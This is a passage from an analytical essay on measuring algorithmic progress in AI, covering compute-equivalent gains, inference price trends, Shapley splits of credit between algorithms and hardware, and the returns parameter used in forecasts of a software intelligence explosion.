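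The estimate could also be too low. OpenAI's newer ordinary models had better algorithms as well as more compute, which makes the fitted curve too steep, so it understates how much extra compute they would have needed to match o1. The benefit varies by subject. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg looked at showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in areas like mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

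A one-time gain of this size can make the yearly rate look much faster for a while. If pre-training became 3-fold more efficient each year for two years, and reasoning added a single factor of 10, the total gain would be 90-fold, or 9.5-fold a year, which is almost exactly Ho's best guess. The rate would then fall back to 3-fold unless developers kept finding improvements of the same size.

It is unclear whether they have done so, because laboratories publish little about the compute they use for post-training. Anthropic has informally given a figure of 3-fold a year for post-training, without explaining it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and its successor o3, but says there is little data on this.

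### Why falling prices measure something else

Estimates of software progress often appear next to figures for the falling price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Prices per token have fallen even faster in some cases. MIRI cites rates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year for three levels of capability.

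These prices depend on hardware and profit margins as well as software. To remove the effect of margins, *The Price of Progress* looks separately at models with public weights, which any company can run and sell, so competition keeps their prices near cost. After a further adjustment for cheaper hardware, the remaining fall in prices is about 3-fold a year. This adjustment may be too small. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running models also depends on memory and the links between chips.

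The remaining factor of 3 looks the same as the 2024 estimate, but it is about inference, the compute needed to run a finished model. Inference can take less compute while training takes more, without any improvement in algorithms or data. Under the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, the best choice for 10²¹ FLOP of training compute was 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, but a model half that size can reach the same loss with about 150 billion tokens. The smaller model takes half as much compute to run but about 26% more to train. A model a quarter of the original size would need more than four times the original training compute.

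Developers of popular models gladly make this trade because they train a model once and run it billions of times. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the rest, because small models trained to imitate the largest ones improve as those models do, and can soon do what once required a large model.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model concerns how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so he needs a rate of algorithmic progress for inference. He prefers the price data for GPQA Diamond, which imply a 3.2-fold improvement a year. But the data cover only a few open models over a short period, so he pools that figure with three estimates based on training and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The pooled rate is a reasonable compromise given how little data there is, but it assumes that training and inference improve at similar speeds.

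METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, classifies the spending needed to reach a fixed score as a measure of cost efficiency. This measure can be calculated only for models that can reach the score, so it shows how quickly existing capabilities become cheaper, not how quickly new ones arrive. Price per token can be a misleading measure of cost. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has a similar price per token to Qwen2.5-72B but costs more to use because it writes many more tokens before it answers.

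## Software's share of AI progress

Epoch AI's regressions can also divide past progress between better algorithms and larger training runs. Researchers had already compared the contributions of better algorithms and faster machines to progress in other kinds of software, and most found that the two were of roughly the same order.

### Solvers, games and simulations

The best-known evidence comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) quotes an early conclusion by Robert Bixby, a developer of the solver CPLEX. He found that over about ten years, faster machines and better algorithms had each made solving about 1,000 times faster. Together, they cut the time for a problem that once took a year to less than 30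 seconds.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), written for MIRI, looked at a wider range of problems and found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. The table gives the domains with the clearest figures.

| Domain | Pace of improvement | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 rating points a year | About half |
| Go | One rank a year | About half |
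| Physics simulations | Varies | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 5% to 15% a year | None (same machine) |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubles each year | None (same machine) |

The chess figure is very noisy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a later analysis of chess programs in which hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

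Grace also warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot. The physics examples, for instance, came from a report that seemed intended to win support for such simulations. According to that report, one type of calculation became 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995 because of hardware, and another 10 million times faster because of algorithms.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by studying 113 families of algorithms that textbooks consider important. Their results suggest that "about half each" is a loose average over very different cases. Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved more than tenfold a year. The share that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% for inputs of a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for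 a billion.

Estimates can differ widely even for a single type of software, such as solvers for mixed-integer programming (linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers). Hernandez and Brown report that these solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a total speedup of almost 700,000-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar software speedup of 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015, and a hardware speedup of 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015. But Koch and colleagues found only a 50-fold gain from software and a 20-fold gain from hardware between about 2001 and 2020.

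The treatment of hard problems probably matters more than the difference in periods. Koch and colleagues reported separately on 149 problems, 62% of the benchmark, that no old solver could finish within 24 hours. Ho and colleagues note that new solvers take 104 seconds on average for these problems. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. Koch and colleagues point out that one could get any speed-up one likes by including more of these problems and allowing more time. The fixed-threshold method has the same weakness on ImageNet, where a hard enough target makes all progress appear to come from algorithms.

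### Why the order matters

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports the most direct test of software against hardware. It compares three old and three new SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Each solver ran on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 200 formulas and a limit of 15 minutes for each. The table gives the number of formulas that at least one of the three solvers in a group could handle.

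| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996 to 2003) | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers (2016 to 2019) | 124 | 198 |

Together, the new computer and the new solvers added 111 formulas. Software's share of the credit depends on which upgrade comes first, and neither order is more correct. The first upgrade adds 37 formulas and the second adds 74, so software gets two-thirds of the credit if the computer comes first and one-third if the solvers do.

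The Shapley value, from game theory, settles this by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Software's contribution is then (74 + 37)/2 = 55.5 formulas, exactly half. Counting only the best single solver in each cell, the numbers are 73, 93, 106 and 195, and software's share rises to 55%.

The ImageNet regression raises the same problem because its formula isn't a simple sum. For a 2022 classifier with 10,000 times AlexNet's compute and 200 times its images, the formula predicts that accuracy rises from 60.7% to 89.1%, a gain of 28.5 points before rounding. The three factors (ten years of better algorithms, the extra compute and the extra images) can be applied in six possible orders.

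| Order | Algorithms | Compute | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, compute, images | 20.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Algorithms, images, compute | 20.3 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Compute, algorithms, images | 8.2 | 17.2 | 3.1 |
| Compute, images, algorithms | 8.0 | 17.2 | 3.3 |
| Images, algorithms, compute | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Images, compute, algorithms | 8.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| Average | 14.2 | 11.3 | 2.9 |

The Shapley shares are 50% for algorithms, 40% for compute and 10% for images. But the share credited to algorithms could be anywhere from 28% to 73%, depending on the order in which the three factors are added.

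The order of the improvements has opposite effects in these two examples. In the SAT experiment, an upgrade adds more if it comes second, because some problems can be solved only with both the new solver and the new computer. In the ImageNet formula, whichever of algorithms or compute improves first adds more, because both push accuracy towards the same ceiling. A Shapley share of 50% doesn't show which pattern is present.

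### The ImageNet shares

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known classifiers. ResNeXt-101 is a refinement of ResNet, BiT-L is a larger network trained on many extra images, and the two ViT models are large vision transformers.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | None |
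| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement and compute for roughly 30% to 55%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the two have been about equally important, which fits the older results for solvers and chess. Measuring the improvement in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of accuracy changes algorithms' share by less than two percentage points.

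Algorithms accounted for most of the progress in the early years and a smaller share later. The formula holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant, so their share can fall only because developers added compute and images faster or because of the shape of the curve.

Erdil and Besiroglu give no intervals for these shares, but the uncertainty must be large because the regression cannot easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. If compute doubled every six months, raising the estimated effect of compute from 0.100 to 0.200, both within the published interval, would cut algorithms' share of the yearly rise in the compute score from 63% to 26%. "About equal" fairly summarizes the central estimates, but the data are also consistent with either algorithms or compute contributing clearly more.

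### The language-model shares

Ho and colleagues made the same calculation for language models. They count additional parameters and training data together as compute scaling. The RNN in the table is an early recurrent network.

| From | To | Parameters | Data | Algorithms | Algorithms (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% | 33% |
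| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% | 13% |

Both versions of the paper summarize the results as 60% to 95% for compute scaling and 5% to 40% for algorithms. The step from the RNN to the LSTM falls outside that range, with 57% for compute and 44% for algorithms in the published version. (The shares don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.) This is the only pair in which both models predate the transformer, so the summary slightly understates how much algorithms mattered in the early years.

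Scale looks more important for language models than on ImageNet, partly because Erdil and Besiroglu list additional images separately from compute. Counting both as scale brings its share of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the vision transformers to 70%, near the bottom of the range for language models.

The shares are also less informative about particular models than the table suggests. Algorithms are credited with only 18% of the progress from the LSTM to the 2018 transformer, although the switch to the transformer was the decade's most important change in network design. The preferred formula has no term for a model's design, so the 18% represents only two years of average algorithmic progress. The formula likewise gives algorithms only 5% for GPT-2 because that model came out soon after the 2018 transformer.

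Ho and colleagues calculated the shares from their best-fitting coefficients and describe the shares as illustrative. They say the results only weakly support the view that compute has mattered more than algorithms. They attribute the fall in algorithms' share to faster growth in compute, which they put at 9% a year between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3, compared with 2% between the 2012 RNN and GPT-2. These can't be ordinary annual growth rates, because they also write that compute doubled about every six months, which is growth of 300% a year.

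### Dividing the growth in effective compute

Ho and colleagues also use a simpler split that avoids the problem of order. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the logarithms of the two add up to the logarithm of effective compute, and each has a definite share of that total.

They estimate that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, the result of doubling every 7.5 months for nine years. They put the growth in physical compute at about a million-fold. Effective compute then grew 22 billion-fold. The share from physical compute is

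log(1,000,000)/log(22,000,000,000) = 6/10.34 = 58%

The paper describes this as slightly under two-thirds, which is high for 58%. That description fits better with the paper's chart, which shows physical compute growing 17 million-fold. Neither figure matches a six-month doubling time, which would give 18 doublings in nine years, or about 260,000-fold growth.

| Growth in physical compute | Basis | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
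|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000-fold | Doubling every six months | 56% | 44% |
| 1 million-fold | The paper's text | 58% | 42% |
| 17 million-fold | The paper's chart | 62% | 38% |

Compute estimates that differ by a factor of 65 change algorithms' share of progress by only six or seven percentage points, because the shares depend on logarithms. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more. If algorithms double effective compute every T months and physical compute doubles every six months, algorithms' share is 6/(6 + T). The preferred formula gives a T of 6.1 months, which makes the share almost exactly half. The published interval for T runs from 2 months, which gives a share of 75%, to 22 months, which gives 21%. The finding that compute contributed more than algorithms is therefore uncertain.

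The 22,000-fold figure is also an extrapolation, far beyond any gain in the data. When Ho and colleagues compared models of similar performance released between 2019 and 2023, the later ones needed 5 to 100 times less compute. (The paper says "per year", but that would contradict the halving times of 11 to 17 months in the same passage.)

In most pairs of models, algorithms account for a larger share of effective compute than of the improvement. One reason is that the preferred formula assigns all algorithmic progress to data, and doubling data lowers the loss less than doubling parameters does, whereas the effective-compute split counts every doubling equally.

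### Hardware, spending and software

The older studies compared software with the speed of a single machine. Training compute also grows when a developer buys more chips or runs them for longer, so comparing software with training compute measures something different.

Moore's law implies a 23-fold improvement in chips over nine years. If training compute grew a million-fold, that leaves a factor of about 44,000 for more chips, longer training and fuller use of each chip. On a logarithmic scale, 42% of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, 13% from better chips and 45% from these other factors, most of which is presumably higher spending. A somewhat faster rate of improvement for AI chips wouldn't change the order.

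Software accounts for 76% of the combined contribution of software and better chips, whereas Grace had found that software contributed at most as much as hardware. But developers increased their spending so quickly that total compute still grew faster than algorithmic efficiency. Most of that growth in compute came from buying more chips rather than from improvements in the chips themselves.

The historical split is also a poor guide to the future, because spending can't keep growing a thousandfold every few years without eventually exceeding the world's output. If spending growth slows while algorithms keep improving at the same pace, algorithms' share of progress will rise.

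### Shares when algorithms need compute

All of these shares assume that one can sensibly separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute. This is hard if they are complements, meaning that each contributes more when there is more of the other. In the extreme case, neither does anything alone. For example, a car needs both an engine and wheels, so it makes little sense to ask what share of its speed comes from the wheels. The Shapley value would still give the wheels 50%, because it splits credit equally between two equally necessary parts.

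The SAT experiment shows a milder version of this. Of the 111 additional formulas solved, 37 came from the new solvers alone, 37 came from the new computer alone, and 37 required both. The true number requiring both may be higher, since the best combination solved 198 of the 200 formulas and had almost no room to improve.

How much the hardware contributed depends on the solver. Twenty years of hardware improvements let Grasp, a solver from 1996, solve only 3 more formulas (76 instead of 73), but let MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solve 118 more (195 instead of 77). On the old computer, MapleSat solved only 4 more formulas than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's developers had tuned it for modern machines.

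Koch and colleagues similarly write that hardware and algorithms "cannot be easily separated". They give the example of a linear program with 29 million variables, which needed about 256 gigabytes of memory when it became public in 2008. A better algorithm would have helped little on the machines of 2001. This dependence may also help explain why software and hardware so often seem to contribute about equally, since the two will tend to advance together if faster machines make new algorithms practical.

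Neural networks show the same dependence. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 91-fold at 10¹⁸. If a developer moves from an LSTM at the smaller scale to a transformer at the larger one, effective compute, measured against the LSTM, grows 91,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 16% of that growth if the developer switches to the transformer before scaling up, and 40% if the developer switches afterward. The logarithmic split is independent of order only if an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale.

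The regressions can't show how strong this dependence is, because developers nearly always combine recent algorithms with recent amounts of compute. Suppose K measures compute and A measures algorithms. If performance equals √(K × A), plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, but if it equals 2KA/(K + A), the scarcer one limits performance.

| Compute (K) | Algorithms (A) | √(K × A) | 2KA/(K + A) |
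|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 100 | 109.5 | 109.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The formulas give almost identical results as long as K and A grow together. They differ only in unusual cases, such as a model trained with 2012 algorithms on a 2023 budget. Almost nobody has trained such a model, so both formulas can fit a dataset of published models about equally well. Fichte and colleagues could measure the effect because they ran old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one.

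A share can still be a useful description of the past. If we assume that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, it is reasonable to say that algorithms supplied about 40% of the growth in effective compute. But it is a mistake to use that number to predict what would happen if algorithms stopped improving or physical compute stopped growing.

Suppose governments capped the size of training runs. If algorithms supply 42% of the growth and keep improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 42% of its former speed, so reaching a given level would take about 2.4 times as long. But some algorithmic gains only appear or grow in larger runs, and the cap would remove those. A limit on all computing would probably slow progress further, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. The regressions don't include the compute used in those experiments.

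## From doubling times to forecasts of an intelligence explosion

A doubling time measures the output of research but not the effort behind it. Suppose two fields double their software efficiency every eight months, but one does so with a constant number of researchers while the other must triple its number every year. If AI systems took over the research and became more productive as the software improved, progress in the first field would soon accelerate, while the same gain in productivity might not even maintain the old pace in the second.

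The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that such an explosion depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a system's thinking becomes when it uses that thinking to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction levels off if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows on its own if the average is above one. The Chicago reactor's average was only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

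Yudkowsky expected AI to end up far above the threshold, but he proposed that people on all sides express their views as growth curves relating cumulative investment to output and check which curves the historical record rules out. He expected this to settle a few questions with a crude yes or no, not to predict exact speeds. Grace's 2013 survey for the same institute collected output curves for six kinds of software. Epoch AI's doubling times describe output for neural networks, but they also leave out investment.

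### The returns parameter

The usual way to add the investment is a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of S = a × R^λ / S^β

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

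For growth to be steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as S^β. The growth rates of software efficiency (g_S) and research effort (g_R) then satisfy λ × g_R = β × g_S, so

r = λ/β = g_S/g_R

This ratio, r, is the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Under steady exponential growth, cumulative effort and yearly effort grow at the same rate, so either one gives the same r.)

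Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate varies with S^(λ − β). If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips, which many researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

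Doubling times change only gradually when r is near the threshold of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) calculate that each doubling takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, and their median assumptions imply a p of 0.3. With that p, each doubling takes about 1% longer than the last if r is 0.95, and about 3% less time if r is 1.2. After ten doublings, or a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, a doubling would take 12% longer than at the start if r is 0.95, and 29% less time if r is 1.2.

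### From eight months to a value of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the language-model estimate with figures for research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They therefore assume that effort triples every year, and they round software progress to a tripling as well, which makes r exactly 1.

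With an eight-month doubling time, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. Effort triples each year, which is 1.58 doublings, so efficiency grows slightly more slowly than effort and r is 0.95. The table gives r for other doubling times and growth rates of effort.

| Doubling time | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort grows 5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
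| 6.1 months | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 22 months | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The published 90% interval for language models, 2 to 22 months, is therefore compatible with anything from rapid acceleration to a marked slowdown. Even the central estimates of Ho and colleagues have different implications. If effort triples yearly, acceleration requires a doubling time below 7.6 months. Their preferred formula gives 6.1 months, which is clearly below that threshold, but their rounded headline figure of eight months is just above it.

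Effort is as hard to measure as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define its growth as a weighted average of the growth in researchers, in compute for experiments and in compute for AI systems that help with research. The weights are each input's share of a company's spending, which outsiders don't know. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

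The eight-month estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, many of them academic, while the staffing figures cover a few companies in later years. If effort across the whole field grew more slowly in the earlier period, the historical r was higher than 0.95.

### How forecasters used the estimates

Some forecasts avoid the question of effort by assuming that past progress will continue. In 2023, Epoch AI published a model of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model projects effective compute and compares it with an estimate of the amount required. That estimate comes from a scaling law, using a method Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach.

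The model's rate of algorithmic progress comes from the ImageNet study: 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in image classification, so the model multiplies this rate by a factor based on a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The factor's median is about 0.66, which lowers the rate to 1.8-fold a year, a doubling about every 14 months. (The technical appendix starts from 0.55 instead of 0.4, which looks like a leftover from an older version.)

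From 2022 to 2029, the central rate gives a 70-fold gain in efficiency, while the ends of the interval give gains of 14-fold and 4,000-fold. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI warned that these figures came from extrapolating trends and were not its overall view.

Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, the biological anchors model, had a median date of around 2050. According to Epoch AI, that may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. She had lowered her estimate of that progress partly because researchers tend to improve most on the tests they use to measure it. Davidson made a similar argument in his 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some of the work to far surpassing people.

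In Davidson's model, unlike the Direct Approach model, the pace of progress depends on investment. It includes research on chips as well as software, rising spending on compute, and AI systems that gradually automate research. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses the same ImageNet rate as the Direct Approach model. In models with this kind of feedback, an error in the historical rate can affect the forecast through both the starting speed and the estimated returns to research.

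AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, relies less on such estimates. Its research supplement, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, starts from how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI, and then estimates how much AI would speed them up. Its median forecast is eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden equate that advance with six years of progress at recent rates, and their own model gives a roughly 20% chance that progress would be even faster than in AI 2027.

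### Published estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden consider image classifiers the best source of data on r. They start from an Epoch AI analysis in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, and then make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Doubled | Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
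| Multiplied by 1.45 | Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls. For example, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 for the first adjustment, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. They give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. That range is coincidentally almost the same as the 0.34 to 3.8 that follows from the language-model interval if effort triples yearly.

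The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the two ImageNet doubling times, nine months from Erdil and Besiroglu and 16 months from Hernandez and Brown. Davidson and Houlden reason that the 16-month figure should exclude progress that came from having larger computers, because Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed. But Erdil and Besiroglu also found fast progress at a fixed accuracy, so the difference between the two doubling times probably has little to do with scale. Without the factor, the same procedure gives an r of about 2.1.

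Davidson and Houlden use these inputs to simulate what would happen once AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. They count gains in capability as well as efficiency, so they assume that software has recently doubled every three months. At 8 times that pace, the first doubling would take about 11 days. In the simulation, r falls to zero as software approaches its physical limits. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

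### Whether better software means more research

The condition that r exceeds 1 depends on the assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Davidson and Houlden build this into their definition of software, by converting every improvement into an equivalent number of additional AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the connection in two steps, through Epoch AI's capability index. Acceleration then requires

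r × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

with effort and efficiency both on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With an r of 1, each index point would have to increase research effort by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

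Cunningham and colleagues think the actual figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded.

This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. At 9% a point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so an r of 1.8 would be enough to cross the threshold. If effort triples yearly, this r means efficiency grows 7-fold a year, or doubles every 4.3 months. Ho and colleagues' pooled interval includes this rate.

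Several of the inputs are probably too favorable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and faster coding speeds up research less than proportionally because research also needs experiments. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models of different ages, so part of the effect attributed to compute probably comes from better algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect each index point to add more to research than it used to, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

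A doubling time may also measure the wrong skill. Software has to get better at research to speed up AI research, but these doubling times track how quickly it improves at predicting encyclopedia articles or classifying photographs. AI may also help with only part of the work. If two necessary steps each take half of a training run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary growth spurts.

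### The case for a higher r

Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency improves 3-fold a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argued in a 2025 report that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, point out that this is too low, and Ho agrees. The 3-fold figure comes from the language-model regression, which covers only pre-training. Ho's best guess for all of training is 10-fold a year.

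This correction raises r by less than the several-fold increase Ho predicts in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. If effort triples each year, increasing the yearly gain from 3-fold to 10-fold raises r from 1 to 2.1. Ho's 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6, so r could be below 1 even after the correction.

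A higher estimate of output also requires a fuller count of effort. Much of the recent gain came from better data and reinforcement learning, on which companies spend billions of dollars. A calculation that includes these gains but counts only researchers and chips as effort will overstate how productive research is. If total effort grew 5-fold a year, a 10-fold yearly gain would mean an r of 1.4. Ho adds that progress may have sped up only recently, in which case it would be wrong to compare the new rate with the growth of effort over the previous decade.

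### The case against progress on fixed compute

The opposite correction comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the largest gains grew with the size of the training run. If past software progress depended on growing compute, r counts some of the gains from larger computers as gains from research effort. Ho writes that he knows of no model of an intelligence explosion that explicitly accounts for this. Some models include the compute that researchers need for experiments, but that is a separate constraint.

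Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem in an appendix with two formulas for capability, C, as a function of algorithms, A, and training compute, T. The usual one is C = A × T. In the alternative, an extreme case, it is

C = min(A, T) × T

so algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 achieves nothing. If T then grows to 1,000, capability jumps to 1 million. Someone who believed the usual formula would divide capability by compute and conclude that algorithms had just improved tenfold, when in fact the better algorithms had been waiting for larger computers. Under the alternative formula, automated researchers with fixed compute would soon reach a ceiling, however many algorithms they invented.

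Forethought estimates the size of the correction from the first version of the experiments. At the compute that the largest models used, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months, compared with 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. With effort tripling yearly, r falls from 1.1 to 0.6. (The ratio of seven to 13 is close to 9/16, so Davidson and Houlden's adjustment may be about the right size after all, though not for the reason they give.)

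However, 10¹⁸ FLOP is a tiny training run, and an intelligence explosion would start with the largest computers in the world. A developer with 2025's compute in 2017 would have received most of the 21,400-fold gain as soon as the transformer and the Chinchilla rule were available. The comparison therefore doesn't show that progress would stop if compute were fixed at a high level. It does undermine the idea of a steady rate of progress, because two innovations account for most of the gain, and two events are too few to predict when the next one will come.

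Cunningham and colleagues offer another reply, based on what economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute, and they could not have tested methods that needed more compute than was available. If compute were fixed, automated researchers would look for different algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Ho accepts that algorithms suited to fixed compute could exist but suspects they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He also notes that the bottleneck may not apply to better data, so AI systems might improve themselves by designing better problems for reinforcement learning.

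It is unclear whether data avoids the problem. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training text helps small runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until not filtering works best. Reinforcement learning may instead become more useful with scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes.

Forethought also argues that scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers might find at the next level. An explosion that began once training runs reached 10³² FLOP could draw on many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. This is possible, but there is almost no evidence for it, less than for the already weak extrapolation from past progress.

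Researchers at METR gathered some direct evidence about AI systems working at a fixed scale by having an AI agent work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, and AI agents have been improving quickly, so this is evidence about mid-2026 systems rather than fully automated research.

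Compute would probably not stay fixed. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain acceleration even if software research alone can't. But the loop is slower than software research because someone has to build the chips and power plants. They cite a 2025 paper on compute slowdowns by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which discusses whether the size of the economy will limit training runs, and note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If software gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would slow them too.

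Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought before looking into it, although he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out. He gives around a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.
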